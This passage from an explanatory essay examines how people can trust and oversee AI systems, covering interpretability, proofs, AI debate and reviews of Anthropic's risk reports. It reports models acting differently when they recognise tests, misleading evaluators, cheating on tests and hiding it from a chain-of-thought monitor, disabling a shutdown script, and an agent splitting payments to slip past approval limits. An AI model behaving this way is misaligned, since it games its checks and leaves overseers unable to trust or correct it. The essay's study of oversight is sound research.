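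A chemist can calculate this score without understanding the model, and she can use it to tell which predictions to doubt, which she can't do with an overall success rate. But a model's repeated predictions can agree and still be wrong. If the model doesn't account for a change to the pocket, it may well put the ligand in the same wrong place 25 times.

### When understanding gives a warning

For many purposes, a good record is enough reason to trust a model. Sailors can rely on a tide table for a familiar harbour because the same forces act every day and they soon notice any error. A good record justifies trust when new cases come from the same source as the old ones, people quickly learn whether the predictions were right, and no single failure would be catastrophic.

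Elsewhere, someone has to judge whether a new case is similar enough to the old ones, and the record doesn't show which similarities matter. CDK2 has 298 amino acids, so the version with 11 replacements is still 96% identical to the original. A chemist would be suspicious anyway, because she knows that the replaced amino acids held the ATP in place. An engineer who knows that the models look up related proteins would also expect errors, even if he knew little chemistry. Neither has to understand millions of parameters to predict the failure, and both could have done so before anyone had recorded one, much as a programmer could have predicted the Ariane 5 overflow.

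Shalyt and colleagues also write that the limits of a model are harder to map when it predicts without explaining. Nobody could have told from the orbit network's near-perfect score that it would fail when tested on forces. A model's record covers only the questions someone thought to test, and people who understand the subject or the model have a better idea of what to test.

A rough account of how a model works can also lead people to distrust it wrongly. In the study by Broster and colleagues, every model got all 25 predictions right for a complex with a similarity of only 4.6% to anything in the training data. Anyone who thought the models were only memorising would have expected them to fail. For another complex, with a similarity of 90.2%, four of six models got none right. So a rough account is best used to choose the next tests. Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes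 after seeing models ignore altered pockets in CDK2 and one other protein. Anyone considering AlphaFold 3 for work on drug resistance now has reason to test it on mutated proteins first.

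## Overseeing AI systems that nobody fully understands

When AlphaFold 3 predicts the wrong position for a drug molecule, the error has no effect until a chemist acts on the prediction. An *AI agent* acts directly, for example by sending emails, running programs or moving money, usually over many steps towards a goal that someone has set. The people responsible for an agent need *oversight*, the ability to judge what an AI system is doing and to correct or stop it.

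### What changes when the model acts

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent matches each invoice to an order and transfers the money. After 3,000 payments without a mistake, the 3/*n* rule would support the claim that its error rate is below one in a thousand, provided that future invoices resemble past ones. But the agent's own actions partly determine what it encounters next. If it emails a supplier to query an amount, the reply may ask it to use a new bank account, which no earlier invoice did. Even someone who fully understood the agent's network couldn't predict a month of its behaviour without also predicting what the suppliers will write.

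An agent can also affect the evidence about itself. In 2025, when Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's makers intend, the rate had dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind researchers, this was largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The model acquired this ability in training, whereas Volkswagen's software was deliberately programmed to detect tests.

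Training can distort the evidence even when a model doesn't detect a test. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used a standard method to train models to win human approval for their answers. The training didn't make the models more accurate, but people who had a few minutes to check an answer approved wrong ones more often than before, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems.

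A model's explanation of its answer may not match the process that produced it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

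Human employees also behave better during inspections and give reasons for their decisions that aren't the real ones. Managers cope because they have a lifetime's experience of how people go wrong, and because auditors check the accounts. Nobody has that much experience of a model released last month, and if a company runs a thousand copies of it, they may all make the same mistake.

### What an overseer needs to know

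The person who supervises the invoice agent needs to foresee roughly how it will handle an unusual request, notice when it has gone wrong, and know how much damage it could do before she stops it. She doesn't need to know what each parameter does. But a fuzzy understanding is little help in foreseeing what the agent will do or noticing its mistakes. If all she knows is that it "works like a careful clerk", she can't tell whether it would send money to the new account.

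Limiting the damage may still be enough. She could require her own approval for payments above £500 and delay all the others by a day. Cheng recommends this approach because controls on what a system is allowed to do don't depend on what happens inside it. Countries likewise don't protect their nuclear weapons just by educating the soldiers who guard them. But someone still has to consider whether the agent could get around the controls by splitting a £5,000 payment into ten payments of £500, or by talking a colleague into approving it. So an overseer needs a working knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, which is much less than understanding the whole network.

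Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do this must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly, remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, override the output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

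The article doesn't require anyone to understand how the system reaches its answers. It covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, so it wouldn't normally apply to the invoice agent. It doesn't apply to hiring yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

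An overseer who understands a model may still miss its mistakes. In a 2021 experiment reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a simple formula that used only the floor area and number of bathrooms. Others had a formula with eight inputs, or one whose workings were hidden. People with the simple, visible formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But those who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large errors, such as overpricing a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded these participants.

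These people understood the formula well enough to use it, but they also needed to notice that the apartment was odd. Later experiments suggest that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made checking the answer much quicker than solving the maze. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

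### Reading the network's internals

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* examine a trained network's parameters and internal activity to work out how it produces its output. Explaining the modular-arithmetic network was one of their early successes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 for much more of this work. He pointed out that the law requires explanations for some decisions, and that a model can predict the behaviour of DNA or proteins without giving biologists any insight.

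Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be over a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they say, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. Researchers could describe only the main patterns in less detail, but they would then miss the unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

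They also cite the poor track record of attempts to explain how networks work. One technique highlights the parts of a picture that a network supposedly relies on, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. In the language model BERT, a single unit seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tested it on a different collection of texts. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a large model called Chinchilla that handled one task, and their account became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly.

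Requiring an explanation to fit in a single paragraph seems too strict. Mathematicians understand a good deal of Mathlib, which nobody can fit into a kilobyte, because they use one named part at a time. An overseer could likewise use many short explanations for different purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends a more optimistic hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. The small networks that researchers have decoded support this hypothesis, but large models have been harder to decode. The Anthropic team that traced how a model adds 36 and 59 said its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

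Some leading researchers have since lowered their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in late 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, which it described as "far out of reach". The team's leader, Neel Nanda, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. But the team thinks partial understanding is already useful, and its main example is Sonnet 4.5.

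The Anthropic researchers first identified a pattern in the network's activity associated with recognising a test. This pattern is a list of numbers called a *steering vector*. They then repeated the tests while subtracting it from the network's activity, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The true rate is still uncertain, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and may have disturbed other things. But the experiment showed that the perfect score was wrong, which the original results alone couldn't have shown.

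This example arguably supports the approach of Hendrycks and Hiscott, who recommend studying patterns of activity across many units instead of tracing the function of each one, much as meteorologists study pressure instead of molecules. Steering works at that level. A more elaborate tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, did no better in this case. It is a second network trained to describe the first one's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item will match a recognisable concept. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found them useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal, but less useful than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

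One simpler method is a *probe*, a short formula that researchers fit to a network's activity to detect something specific, such as a harmful request. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that probes are boring but "actually work", and that people will need a portfolio of methods to gain confidence in a system. The objection about unusual cases applies to probes too, because researchers train a probe on examples and it may miss a kind of deception that the examples don't include. Nanda's team warns that a lie detector could do very well in tests even if it catches only models that write "I should lie now".

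A fairer test of these methods is whether people can find something that others have hidden. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret goal, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. The three that succeeded had access to the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. Access to the inside of a model can therefore help an overseer a great deal, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

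Critics worry that the pragmatic turn gives up too soon. A commenter on the DeepMind essay asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance what their theories would be useful for. The essay accepts that undirected research sometimes produces the most important ideas and that some of the field should continue with it, but it asks researchers to check their ideas regularly against predictions that could fail.

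### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

Michie's criterion judges an explanation by how well people perform after studying it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proposed testing an explanation of a network by using it to prove that the network is accurate. A good explanation should lead to a short proof of a strong guarantee.

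Researchers trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest. Running a network on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists proves how accurate it is, but that proof is very long and requires no understanding of how the network works. At the other extreme, an empty proof guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%.

By examining one of the networks, the researchers found that it pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number to which it pays most attention. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can use these facts to avoid checking every list separately. The researchers devised 102 versions of the proof, which used different amounts of the explanation. Three of them illustrate the trade-off:

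| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it tries every list | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into parts | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Much more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees, though the guarantees were stronger when the explanation was more faithful. The 70.2% is how much of the network's accuracy the short proof could account for, so it doesn't mean that the network was wrong 30% of the time.

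The guarantees weaken because every network contains small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of +1 or −1 at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10 in either direction. But a proof can't rely on this unless somebody has shown why the errors cancel, so it has to allow for a total of 100. In one of the short proofs, a cruder way of handling the irregularities reduced the guarantee from 63% to almost nothing. Gross and colleagues regard this as a central obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

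Later researchers have applied the test to other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine symmetries, a task which earlier researchers had explained in two competing ways. Wu's team couldn't obtain a useful guarantee from either explanation. Their own, more complete explanation led to a proof that ran about three times faster than trying every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The proof also showed how far the explanation fell short for the rest.

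The earlier work on modular arithmetic had identified the waves but left one layer of the network largely unexplained. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) found that this layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each unit.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general aim as finding explanations for which nobody can shorten the proof without weakening the guarantee, or strengthen the guarantee without lengthening the proof. This is a good standard for comparing explanations, but a less promising way to certify an AI agent. The proof needs an exact definition of success and of the cases the network will meet, and nobody can list every email that suppliers might send. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center in California have proposed a weaker kind of argument that treats unexplained irregularities as unrelated until someone finds a connection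 between them. That would avoid the worst-case assumption, but it would give an estimate instead of a guarantee.

### Letting a weaker judge decide

An overseer may not need to understand an AI system if another system can point out its mistakes. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides who wins. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

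Suppose one AI gives a total for 1,000 invoices and the other says it is wrong. The judge has no time to add them all, so the first AI must give a total for each half of the list, and the second says which half contains the error. They keep halving the disputed part, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can look up. Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle questions that would take far too long to work through directly, such as who can force a win in many board games.

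Experiments suggest that debate helps judges who lack information. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read, though the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the judge hadn't seen the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had all the information and was only less able than the debaters, which is closer to the situation of a person overseeing a system whose reasoning she can't follow.

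A dishonest debater may also use an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. An argument might have 100 technical steps, of which exactly one is false, and neither AI may know which. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge the mistake. Any step it challenges will probably turn out to be right, so it will seem to be making excuses. With the invoices, by contrast, either debater could recalculate any part of the total.

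Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the *prover*, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low. The two AIs argue about that claim in the same way until they reach one that the judge can check.

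The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. It can assign each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being true, and if the prover can't find the flaw either, it can't gain by challenging any of these probabilities. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument is no longer convincing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

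One of these assumptions is that the verdict doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The example violates this assumption, because if each step were 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be about 90%, and no one could say with confidence which of the two figures was right. A true conclusion supported only by such fragile arguments may therefore lose the debate. The Riemann proof would be an extreme case, because a single false step among its 17 million lines could ruin it. Lean solves the problem there, but questions about whether an agent has behaved honestly rarely come in a form that Lean can check. The result is also a theorem about ideal strategies, which trained debaters may not follow.

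### Reasoning written for people to check

Current language models usually work through a problem in writing before answering. Overseers can read this *chain of thought*, but training a model only to get the right answer tends to make its reasoning harder to follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they trained a model this way, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions.

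Researchers trained a large model against a smaller one, the *verifier*, which had to decide whether each solution was right. Sometimes the larger model had to convince the verifier with a correct solution, and sometimes with a wrong one. The verifier learned to tell them apart, and the larger model learned to write correct solutions in a form that the verifier could check. People also became more accurate at judging these solutions, although only the smaller model had judged them during training.

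The model trained for checkable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. The same training also made the deliberately wrong solutions more likely to fool people. An overseer therefore benefits from this training only if she can be confident that she is using the helpful version of the model.

Readable reasoning may also fail to reveal what a model is doing. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are old now, but the experiment shows that a plausible chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer. The Navier–Stokes paper posed a similar problem because its written argument differed in places from the computer-checked proof.

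Penalising a model for reasoning that reveals cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated this intention in its written reasoning, or chain of thought. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed cheating. With enough training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. They suggest that companies should not train the chain of thought directly, even if the resulting model is somewhat less capable or less polished.

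That advice works only while models reason in words. Shalyt and colleagues note that researchers have begun to explore language models that reason in lists of numbers instead. If such models turn out to be more efficient, companies that want reasoning people can read will have to give up some performance.

For now, an overseer can treat a chain of thought as a source of hypotheses and test them. Nanda's team did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, rather than trying to survive, as it had appeared to be. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time, as this explanation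 predicted. The change in behaviour supported the explanation, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the model's stated reasoning alone.

### A judgement that rests on limited ability

Companies have to decide whether to use their models before any of these methods is complete. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It first claims that they were unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst results. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review may find mistakes that people can confirm, but it isn't independent evidence that Claude is safe.

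In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on the safeguards or on the training meant to make the models behave well. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

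If a model lacks the ability to do harm, that is a good reason to feel safe, whatever its goals. Judging a model's ability also requires less understanding of it than judging its goals does. But testers have to measure the ability, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and warned that models' awareness of being evaluated could weaken the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's August report lists the same concern among its limitations, along with the possibility that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly as models grow. Testers therefore need to assess each new model's ability, and limited ability will no longer be a reason to feel safe once a model is capable enough to do harm.

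Outsiders also have trouble checking these judgements. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing. Readers of the assessment are in the position of Hardwig's patient, who trusts a doctor without seeing the reasons. METR also says that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

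Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that society can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgements. She thinks it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety, because nobody has a settled method for assessing whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. When a model scores well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has made it behave better or only taught it to pass the tests.

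There are already signs that limited ability won't be a sufficient reason for much longer. In November, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.
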